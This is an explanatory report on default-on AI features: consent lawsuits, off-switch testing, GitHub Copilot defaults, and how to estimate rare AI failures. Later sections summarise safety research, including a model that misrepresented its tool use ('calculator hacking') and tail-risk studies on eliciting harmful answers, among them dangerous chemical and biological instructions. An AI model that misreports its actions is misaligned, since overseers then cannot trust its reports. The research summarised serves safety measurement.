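Wise did not rule that leaving Gemini on amounts to consent. The case failed at an earlier stage, and the judge allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They have since filed an amended complaint, in which they say Google turned the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (August 18, 2026).

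The ruling nevertheless favors companies that switch AI on by default and let users turn it off. If an assistant reads mail in the background, the company has the records of what it read, but users have to describe that reading before they can get the records through the court. Users who know enough about the feature to sue over it can also turn it off.

The result can differ when a court reaches the question of consent. In June 2026 another California judge let users of Google's Chrome browser pursue wiretap and privacy claims over data collection. Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that Google had not shown at that stage that the users consented. Once plaintiffs have a plausible injury, a company may need better evidence of agreement than an unchanged setting.

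### People who never had the setting

Someone who emails a Gmail user about a divorce may have no Google account, no notice that Gemini could read the message and no setting to turn it off. Even if the recipient has agreed to everything, that agreement does not settle what a company may do with the sender's information.

*Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* (Zhou, 2025) reports that California's wiretap law generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential communication. The federal wiretap law usually requires only one party's consent. Wise's reason for refusing an order against Google would also be harder to apply to an outside correspondent, who has no setting to turn off.

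In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let a lawsuit proceed over Google's scanning of Gmail messages for keywords (Robertson, *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning*). She rejected the idea that people consent to interception for any purpose just by emailing a Gmail user. But in 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. Their silence alone didn't show whether they had impliedly consented, because that depended on what each person knew about the scanning, which varied too much to decide for everyone together.

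Newer lawsuits involve people whose agreement no account setting could have recorded. Callers to customer service lines accuse Google of listening through AI software that other companies bought. Google was still trying to have their claims dismissed in September, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* covers a suit over home security cameras that allegedly collected the biometric data of people walking past. Nobody has proved these allegations.

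European law gives rights to people who email the account holder. Their names and what they write about themselves are their personal data, wherever the email is stored. A company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis has to weigh their interests too, and they have less reason than the account holder to expect an AI to process their messages. They can also object, but they are unlikely to if they don't know that an assistant processed their message.

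Meetings are easier to handle than email because a host can tell guests before the meeting starts that an AI is taking notes. A guest can then object or leave, though refusing may be difficult if the host is a client or an employer. Email correspondents get no such chance, so the best way to protect them is probably to limit what the feature does. A tool that improves the user's own draft raises fewer problems than one that reads the whole inbox, and keeping other people's messages out of training would remove one of the more lasting effects.

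### When an administrator decides

Employees may not control the setting themselves. When an administrator enables Copilot for 5,000 people on the employer's behalf, that decision does not count as consent from each of them. Asking each employee may not produce valid consent either, because they may fear the consequences of saying no. The EDPB's guide uses employer and employee as its example of an imbalance of power that can make consent invalid. An employer in the EU therefore usually needs another legal basis and has to tell employees what the tool does with their data.

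There is a reasonable ethical case for letting the employer decide. People who take an office job accept that the employer will choose the accounting software, and few would expect to be able to veto it. An assistant that drafts work documents may be no different. The case is weaker when the same tool reads private messages on a work account, or when a manager can use its meeting summaries to judge who contributed, because employees did not accept these uses merely by taking the job.

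Sometimes the administrator has not decided either, as when Microsoft enables Claude for European organizations that have not chosen a setting. The administrator's inaction then determines which company handles thousands of employees' data, and the employees may never learn there was a choice. The employer remains responsible under the GDPR for whatever the setting allows.

Collective bargaining can protect employees in some ways that individual consent cannot. In Germany, employees elect a works council, which has a say over technology that can monitor their behavior or performance and can refuse it without exposing any one person. Employees also need to find out what their employer does with their data, and Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. This may become harder, because the Commission's omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data protection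 rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026).

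## How to design and test the way to turn AI off

A setting that turns off an AI feature is worth little if people can't find it or it doesn't do what they expect. Courts and regulators already rely on such settings. Judge Wise did so in the case over Gemini in Gmail, and the EDPB counted an opt-out among its safeguards. Their reliance is misplaced if the setting doesn't work, but an outsider can check most of what matters without special equipment.

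### Six questions

The tester needs an ordinary account, a second device and a few people who use the product but have never looked for the setting. It helps to start by listing what the product could do before it had AI, such as checking spelling, because a missing function is easy to overlook until someone needs it.

1. Can people find the control? Ask each person to turn the feature off without searching the web for instructions, and time them.
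2. How many steps does refusing take compared with accepting? Count every click, confirmation and restart in both directions.
3. Does the control stop the processing or only hide a button? Look for signs that the software still reads the material or sends it to a model.
4. Can a person refuse this feature and keep the older ones? Go through the list of functions again with the AI off.
5. Does the choice last? Install the next update, sign in on the second device and look at the setting again.
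6. Does the product ask again? Use it normally for a month and write down every invitation to turn the feature back on.

A handful of testers can show that a switch is hard to find, but they can't show that nearly everyone will find it. If one in five users couldn't find the setting, all five testers in a small trial would still find it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company with a billion users needs a larger trial that includes people who are not comfortable with computers.

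When a feature is on by default, accepting it takes no steps, so for the second question it is fairer to compare turning the feature off with turning it back on. The tester should also count how often a person has to refuse. Adding "-ai" to a search is a single step, but someone who searches ten times a day would have to do it 3,650 times a year.

The third question is the hardest to answer from outside. The browser extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed AI Overviews from the page, but Google presumably still generated them. That hardly matters to a reader who only wants the links, but it matters a great deal with an assistant that reads mail, because many people object to the reading itself, which can continue after the assistant's button is removed.

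To check whether the off switch works, a tester can turn the feature off and then plant an invented fact, such as a made-up invoice number, in an email. The tester then asks the same company's assistant about it in another app. If the assistant produces the number, it can still get at the mail. If it doesn't, the result proves little, because the software may have read the email without the number appearing in an answer. Network monitoring software can show that an app is contacting a server, but encryption usually hides what the app sends.

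The software maker can directly test whether the off switch works by counting the requests that reach its AI models from accounts with the feature off. There should be none, and an outside auditor could confirm the count.

### What three researchers found in 53 apps

These questions are based on designs that people actually meet, many of which Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) recorded in *Imposing AI*. In early 2024, the three design researchers noticed AI icons appearing throughout their own software. That September they began collecting screenshots and descriptions of every AI-related change they came across. They also asked colleagues, friends and family for examples, and posted open calls on the social network Mastodon from an account with over 1,000 followers. In four months they gathered 90 examples from 53 apps. They included only features labeled as AI, in products that had previously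 worked without generative AI.

They grouped the examples by strategy and gave each strategy a tag, such as "takes up space" or "unremovable." They then went back through the whole collection to see whether they could apply the tags reliably, and compared the results with an existing classification of dark patterns.

One strategy was to make AI features more prominent or easier to open than the rest of the interface. On LinkedIn, a pop-up and a banner for an AI feature took up more than half of the space. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, while unused chats with real people moved down. In the note-taking app Notion, pressing the space bar opened the AI assistant, while every other command required a slash. This made it easy to open the assistant by accident.

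The other strategy was to present AI as magic or as a colleague, with sparkle icons, purple gradients and names such as Copilot and Companion. Beignon and colleagues argue that this hides the AI's weaknesses. For example, the search engine Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, even though it appeared long after the ordinary results.

In several of the examples, users could not easily refuse AI. Strava, an app for tracking runs and bike rides, added AI comments to people's workouts and gave them no way to turn the comments off. YouTube let users turn off automatic dubbing for one video at a time, but apparently not for all videos. Stopping X from training AI on personal data took five steps. Notion's menu let users delete every kind of database field except the AI summary, which could only be "ignored." Apps also tended to offer options such as "maybe later" instead of a plain no,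 and on Google Play, turning off an AI feature was not permanent.

The study can't show how common these designs are. Its examples came mainly from apps, most of them American, that the researchers used every day, and people who answer a call for AI-related changes may well be more annoyed by them than most users. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that the collection isn't representative and give no counts for that reason. They sorted the examples together, so the study doesn't measure how often independent judges would agree. Part of the collection was already out of date when they submitted the paper. The researchers did not ask users whether they had noticed or minded the designs.

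Their standard of harm is also unusual, because they call some defaults bad partly on the grounds that generative AI uses energy and water. A reader who is less worried about that might classify some examples differently. They also concede that the patterns are "not deceptive per se," because users know they are using AI. The collection is most useful as a list of things to look for, since one clear example is enough to show that a design exists and that a test should be able to detect it.

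### Google's Web filter and Bing's extension

Google still offers no setting to turn off AI Overviews, so its users have only the Web filter and the other workarounds that Corbett tried.

Microsoft has gone further with Bing. On June 5, 2026, its head of search announced a preview of a browser extension that turns AI summaries and related features on or off with one click (PPC Land, *Bing now lets you turn off AI search results with one click*, 2026). Users can also add "-ai" to a search, as on Google, without installing anything. Microsoft released the extension on November 12, saying its research showed that users wanted to choose whether AI was involved (Windows Central, *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search*).

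The extension also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, and the Chrome preview opened Bing in every new tab. This is clear from the store listings, but users can't get the toggle without the new default. That makes no difference to people who already use Bing for everything, but others could keep Bing as their default long after they stop wanting to avoid AI. Many of the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to switch to Bing for two days kept using it afterwards.

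It isn't clear why Microsoft used an extension. Windows Central found no explanation for the lack of a toggle on the Bing website. However, an undated Pureinfotech guide, *How to turn off Copilot AI responses on Bing search results*, describes one in the menu at the top right of the results page. Microsoft may have removed that toggle, or it may control fewer features than the extension. Anyone testing Bing should check that menu first.

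The table applies the six questions to the two designs.

| Question | Google's Web filter | Bing's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Can people find it? | Partly: it is on the results page, but the name "Web" doesn't mention AI | Partly: the name mentions AI, but users must look in an extension store |
| How many steps? | One for each search, or six to make it permanent in Chrome | One installation, then one click |
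| Does it stop processing? | It shows only links; outsiders can't tell whether a model still runs | Probably: PPC Land infers that it signals the user's choice to Bing's servers |
| Are older features kept? | Not with the permanent version, which cost Corbett the calculator and fact boxes | The links remain, but the browser's default search engine changes |
| Does the choice last? | Only with the permanent version | Yes, from search to search, but only in Chrome and Edge |
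| Must the user refuse again? | Yes, at the next search, unless the filter is permanent | No, while the extension stays on |

Bing's extension is better for someone who never wants AI answers, mainly because that person has to refuse only once. Google's filter suits someone who occasionally wants to avoid an AI answer without changing anything else, although "-ai" also works for this on both search engines. An account setting that worked in every browser and didn't change the default search engine would do better than either on most of the six questions.

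### Gmail, Apple, Firefox and Teams

Gmail's Smart Features setting covers too much, because turning it off also disables the spelling check, and too little, because the AI writing tools in Google Docs and Slides stay on. Testers therefore have to check related apps as well as the one with the switch.

Apple Intelligence does well on the first two questions because it has a single toggle. The fifth question needs more attention, since Apple has used a system update to turn the features on. The tester has to turn Apple Intelligence off, install the next update and check that it is still off. Updating a phone whose owner has never changed the setting doesn't test whether an update leaves the features off for someone who has refused them.

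Since version 148, released on February 24, 2026, Firefox's desktop settings have had a section for AI. According to a statement from the browser's maker, Mozilla, quoted in FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026), users can block all "current and future generative AI features" in one place or manage each feature separately. Blocking future features is useful because someone who turns off today's five features one by one will find a sixth running after the next update, unless the maker leaves it off. Firefox users still have to find the block and turn it on, and because the section is in the desktop browser, the second device in the test should be a phone.

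In a meeting, one person's setting affects everyone. Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, reported in July that Microsoft was simplifying the controls in Teams, its video meeting software. Organizers with a license can turn off Copilot, the Facilitator agent and Intelligent Recap, which summarizes a meeting afterwards. This helps guests, who usually have no setting of their own, but they still depend on the organizer to turn these features off.

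To test the Teams controls, an organizer could hold a short meeting with all three tools off and check afterwards whether a summary or transcript has appeared anywhere. Another useful test is a meeting in which the organizer has no license but a guest does, since Microsoft's new controls are for licensed organizers.

Sometimes the way to avoid AI is outside the settings menus. Home subscribers could avoid Copilot by moving to a plan called Microsoft 365 Classic, but according to Australia's consumer regulator, they learned of it only after they started to cancel. A tester who checks only the menus would miss that option, so it is worth starting a cancellation to see what the company offers.

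### When an administrator does nothing

In a company, usually an administrator has to find the switch. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and work on it together, sells a version of Copilot that writes and reviews code. Administrators can enable or disable each feature for their programmers, or leave it unconfigured.

GitHub has changed what happens to settings that customers leave unconfigured. In November 2025, it fixed an error so that any policy a large customer left unconfigured would be disabled in that customer's organizations. It said policies should stay restricted unless an administrator "explicitly enables or delegates" them (GitHub, 2025). Less than a year later, it announced nearly the opposite rule: from October 22, 2026, generally available features left unconfigured would follow a new global default, which GitHub had set to enabled. Digital Matters'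 *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) quotes the documentation: "If you don’t take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

GitHub had already made a similar change for AI models. Its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) gave administrators 28 days' notice that models they had never configured would change from "unconfigured" to "inherits default" and then follow the global setting whenever it changed. GitHub began enforcing the rule gradually on August 26, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026). Digital Matters reports that the change turned on Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for organizations that had never touched the setting.

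GitHub's October plan does well on several of the six questions. GitHub announced it on September 24, so administrators again had 28 days to respond, and a banner in the settings showed how many eligible policies were unconfigured. A single setting, Disabled, keeps current and future features off until an administrator approves them. GitHub also promised not to override explicit choices, and features still in preview stay opt-in.

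These measures come fairly close to meeting the conditions under which silence might count as agreement, and reading such notices is part of an administrator's job. But many small companies have no full-time administrator. Neither GitHub's announcement nor its documentation lists every feature affected, so even a careful administrator must go through the settings page to find out what would change. The programmers whose code Copilot reads may not have seen the banner.

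GitHub's choice of which settings to leave off by default was also questionable. It kept open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models that require data retention off by default. But the October change included the policy for MCP servers, which connect Copilot to tools and data outside the code. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, by Convective, a company that sets up AI coding tools, calls this the setting "with the most reach" and says it should never be left to a default. Data retention raises a privacy problem, but a connection to a live database could let a mistake spread well beyond the code.

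When a large customer chooses "Let organizations decide," some organizations may never make a decision. Convective warns that any organization that hasn't configured its settings will follow the default. It advises customers to set every policy explicitly, tell each organization's owner what was decided, and choose Disabled if they have no process for reviewing new AI features.

It may also be getting harder to turn off one AI feature while keeping another. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that its cloud agent and two versions of Copilot Chat would merge into "a single experience and policy." An agent carries out programming tasks, while a chat window mainly answers questions. Administrators may no longer be able to use the main setting to allow only the chat.

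GitHub Copilot's model policy can create extra work for companies that turn off the default. GitHub is retiring ten models between November 16 and December 18. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* explains that the suggested replacements switch on automatically unless an administrator has disabled them or turned off the global default. When Claude Haiku 4.5 is retired on December 14, for example, programmers at a company that kept the default should find Claude Haiku 5.5 already available. At a company that turned it off, somebody has to enable the new model by hand. KBY Technologies notes that the companies that reviewed the tools most carefully are the most likely to have turned off the default. GitHub could make the switch easier for them by asking their administrators, before each retirement, whether they approve the replacement.

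The same retirements show that removing a button doesn't prove the feature behind it is off. Programmers can no longer select Claude Opus 5, but GitHub says it remains available as a fallback after a refusal. KBY Technologies takes this to mean that Copilot can still send a request to Opus 5 when the programmer's chosen model declines it.

### The case against a master switch

Firefox's general block and GitHub's Disabled setting both let a person refuse everything at once. The main objection to such a master switch is that people now depend on some of what AI does. A deaf employee may follow meetings through automatic captions, and a blind one may rely on AI-written image descriptions. An email service may use a language model to spot fraudulent invoices. Someone who turns off "AI" to remove a writing assistant probably doesn't mean to lose any of these, and may not connect the setting with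 the missing captions months later. The risk is greater when an administrator turns AI off for 5,000 people, some of whom have needs the administrator doesn't know about.

This is a good argument against a switch that turns off every feature that uses a model. Losing Gmail's spelling check is a mild example of the harm such a switch can do. The argument is weaker against having a master switch at all, because the maker decides what the switch covers. The switch could turn off the features that write for the user, summarize or take actions, and leave captions, image descriptions and fraud checks under their own controls. Before the user confirms, the software could list what will stop working and what will stay on.

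Exceptions can be abused. A company that wanted to keep its assistant running could call it a security tool, so an exempt function should do only the job that justifies the exemption. A fraud check, for instance, needs to read an incoming email, but not to summarize it or keep it to train a writing assistant. People should also be able to turn the function off separately, unless doing so would put others at risk, as it might on a company network.

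Software needs the master switch as well as separate toggles. With toggles alone, people who want no AI at all would have to find another one every time the maker added a feature. Separate toggles suit people who need control over individual uses, such as the largest group in Verasight's survey, who want AI summaries off for only some searches.

Blocking future features also has a drawback, because someone who turned everything off in 2026 might never hear about a captioning tool released in 2027 that they would have wanted. The maker could leave the new tool off and mention it in the release notes and on the page with the master switch. A pop-up that interrupted someone writing a letter would fail the sixth question.

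## How to estimate how often rare failures reach people

An off switch protects only the people who use it, and most people leave a feature on if it is on by default. A tail failure is a harmful output or action so rare per use that ordinary testing may miss it. A failure that happens once in a million uses may still reach somebody every day. A short multiplication gives a rough estimate of how many to expect, although some of the inputs are hard to find.

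### The exposure formula

The expected number of harmful failures a day is the product of five terms:

harmful failures per day = N × u × s × p × h

The table defines them for an imaginary email service that has added AI summaries.

| Term | Meaning | Example (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|---|
| N | People who have the feature on | 200 million |
| u | Occasions per person per day when the feature could run | 5 emails opened |
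| s | Share of those occasions when it does run | 10%, because it summarizes only long emails |
| p | Share of runs that fail | 1 in 100,000 |
| h | Share of failures that cause harm | 1 in 50 |

The first three terms give the exposure, here 100 million summaries a day. About 1,000 of those summaries would be seriously wrong, and about 20 would cause some harm, such as a missed payment.

A default mainly changes N. The maker also controls s and can reduce exposure by running the feature less often. Google, for example, shows an AI Overview for only some searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An overview appeared for 64.7% of the searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more AI answers because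 they are more likely to type a full question.

The estimate depends on the number of runs, which a count of users doesn't measure. In Google's monthly user counts for AI Overviews, for example, someone who sees one overview a month counts the same as someone who sees thirty a day. A maker that logs every run should use the log instead of multiplying N, u and s.

The failure rate also has to use the same unit as the exposure. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, or about 13 per overview. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 12% of overviews would contain an error. Multiplying the number of overviews by the 1% error rate for claims would miss most of the faulty overviews.

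Multiplying averages can mislead when two terms rise together. In the imaginary example, long emails trigger the summaries and are probably also harder to summarize, so the maker has to measure p on long emails rather than on all emails. If groups of users differ a lot, multiplying the terms for each group and adding up the results is safer.

The harm term, h, is usually the least certain because it depends on what people do after a failure. A wrong summary does no damage if the reader opens the email anyway. People who never notice an error can't report it, so complaints are a poor guide to h. Without better evidence, a maker should report the number of failures and the number of harmful failures separately, so that a guess about h doesn't hide a large p.

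### What a clean test can rule out

Testers often find no failures at all. This does not show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p is likely to be. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper limit on p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were above the limit, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up a failure.

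The table applies the rule to a feature that runs 100 million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on p | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

At about 100 million uses a day, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with 30,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident that failures average no more than one a day, the maker would need about 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

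The true rate, p, may be far below the upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. But a rate well below the limit can still matter. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 runs will show no failures about 90% of the time, and the feature will still fail 1,000 times a day.

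The rule also assumes that testers recognize every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If the person or program grading the AI's answers catches only half the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Repeating one prompt 10,000 times shows little about other prompts, and trying each prompt only once can miss rare failures, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 requests for harmful help. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When its wording could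 vary and it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. These percentages don't carry over to email summaries, but they show that a model can answer a prompt safely once and still fail on the same prompt later.

### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of what people will do with the feature. Such a sample is hard to get when a feature is on by default, because its users include people who would never have joined a trial. Volunteers may try an email assistant on ordinary work messages. Once it is on for everyone, it will also summarize hospital letters, messages that mix two languages and threats from a former partner.

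In the earlier example of one billion users, the default added 850 million people to the 50 million who would have turned the feature on themselves. Suppose everyone with the feature uses it once a day, and it fails once in a million uses for the 50 million but once in 100,000 for the others. There are then 50 failures a day if the feature is off by default and 8,550 if it is on. Turning it on by default multiplies the number of people using it by 18 and the number of failures by 171.

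The tenfold difference between the groups is invented, but differences of that size do occur. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Testing on real requests is the most direct remedy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers take past conversations, strip out identifying details, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. They then count how often the new answers contain misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the model GPT-5.4, they committed to predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates.

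OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several models. That is accurate enough to be useful, but for GPT-5.4 the simulation was not clearly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It came closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviors. It did better on behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, where a forecast is most valuable, coming closer for 8 of 11.

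The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. At that rate, a feature that runs 100 million times a day would fail 35,200 times daily instead of the expected 1,700. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the test software and the real product, which they think can be fixed, rather than to changes in what people asked.

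OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million uses a day, a behavior slightly rarer than that would still occur almost 500 times a day.

A maker about to switch a feature on for everyone also has no record of how the new users will use it. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match use after a major product change. Its sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so its age may explain the difference better than its reliance on volunteers.

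An email provider could test the feature under more realistic conditions by running it silently on the mail of people who don't have it yet and checking the summaries without showing them to anyone. But an AI would be reading those people's mail without their consent. Paying a varied group of people to test the feature on their own mail costs more but avoids this problem.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

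A count of failures in testing leaves out the prompts that almost caused one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for these by measuring, for each prompt, the probability that the model's answer will show a particular bad behavior. They call this the elicitation probability. It is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities, known as the extreme quantiles. A larger collection of prompts will usually contain some with even higher probabilities.

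Jones and colleagues found that the elicitation probability of the worst prompts rises fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows. In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast continues as follows.

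| Prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | Fails about 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | Fails about 1 time in 60 |

If the testers tried each of the 1,000 prompts once, none would be likely to fail. But at least one of 100,000 users would probably write a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a roughly straight line:

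ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The estimate comes from fitting a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extending the line to larger values of n.

In many of their experiments, the researchers asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Underestimates matter because they can lead a maker to release something unsafe.

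With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 100 failures a day could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can shift it. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million runs a day is a factor of 100,000. They expect the method to extend further, but they did not study what happens when different people write the prompts, so the forecast does not account for how a default's unfamiliar users might prompt differently.

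The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and getting them by asking the same thing thousands of times takes a lot of computing. Angell and colleagues reduce the computing needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so it is mainly useful to the model's maker.

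Outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method designed for this situation. It works in stages, each of which keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates similar ones from them. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for extremely long answers and ten of them for endless repetition. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, which don't resemble anything a person would type. The paper therefore describes its results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence." A buyer can use them to help compare two models, but not to find p for an email assistant.

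### Why failures can arrive together

The exposure formula gives an average, and the same average can describe very different situations. Suppose a feature runs 100 million times a day and fails 100 times a day on average. If the failures are independent, there will be between 70 and 130 failures on nearly every day. But the feature might instead work perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and fail 10,000 times on the day of a faulty update. A support team that can handle 100 complaints a day would be overwhelmed, and many people could act on the same mistake before anyone could warn them.

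Updates have this effect because everyone uses the same model. Calculator hacking, for example, arrived with GPT-5.1, a version of ChatGPT's model. An opt-in feature can get a bad update too, but fewer people will have it on. When a feature is on by default, the update also reaches people who don't know they have it and so have no reason to be more careful that day.

Clean tests of one version are therefore weak evidence about the next. To keep the upper limit at one failure a day, a maker that updates its model every month would need 300 million clean tests each month. The failure rate can also change between model releases. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more during the life of one model than from that model to the next. OpenAI changed its models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

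News events can also concentrate exposure on particular days. On April 2, 2026, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission, 32.1% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues tried produced an AI Overview, compared with 13.7% over the whole study. There were also more trending searches than usual, so their sample for that day contained more than four times the average number of overviews. If the model handled breaking news poorly, the errors would appear mostly on such days, which might come during an election or an epidemic. The errors wouldn't all be the same, because Google can give different answers to the same search seconds apart.

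A maker should use the formula to work out both the average and how many people a bad update would reach before anyone could withdraw it. At 100 million runs a day, an update that fails once in 1,000 runs causes about 4,200 failures an hour.

### Wrong answers in AI Overviews

In April 2026 the New York Times published an analysis of AI Overviews that soon led to headlines about millions of wrong answers an hour. At the newspaper's request, the AI startup Oumi had tested the overviews with SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. Oumi's software typed the questions into Google, saved the overviews and had another AI model, GPT-5, compare them with the known answers. Across 4,326 searches, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini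 3, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot reported more than 57 million, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%.

Both figures leave out s, the share of searches that produce an overview. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year. That works out at about 26 million an hour, and matches a 9% error rate with overviews on half of all searches. Half was a reasonable guess, since Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported in July that the analytics company Similarweb put the share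 at about 43% and itsSemrush counterpart at about 48%.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% of overviews are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% (assumed) | 51 million |
| 50% (assumed) | 26 million |
| 48% (Semrush) | 25 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 22 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

The last row is probably too low for Google as a whole, because about half of the trending searches in that study were about sports, where overviews are less common. If the 9% applies to ordinary searches, which it may not, 20 to 25 million an hour is a more plausible estimate.

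Google's main objection was that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes." Google's researchers had already published a corrected set of 1,000 questions. The paper introducing it, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), lists wrong answers, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics among the original's faults. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. But if bad answer keys accounted for three percentage points of a 9% error rate, the estimate would fall by a third, from 26 million errors an hour to 17 million, assuming overviews appear on half of all searches.

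The questions are also unusually hard. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong in a first round. The error rate on everyday facts is therefore probably lower. But many searches are for advice on health or money, and a test with one short correct answer to each question is weak evidence of how well overviews handle those.

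Oumi's method could have introduced other errors. When no overview appeared, its software retried the search several times. Google says it shows overviews when it is confident in their quality, so Oumi may have collected some answers that most people would not have seen. Oumi also had to leave out overviews whose sources it couldn't retrieve, and it checked only a small sample of the AI judges' verdicts by hand. Chance is a minor problem by comparison, since even 1,000 usable answers would put the estimated error rate within about two percentage points of the true one.

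The 91% covers only the answer to the question, so an overview counted as correct could still contain other errors. For example, Google gave the right age at death for a former baseball player but the wrong date. Oumi separately checked whether the cited sources supported each overview. Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, so the update made overviews more accurate but harder to verify. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

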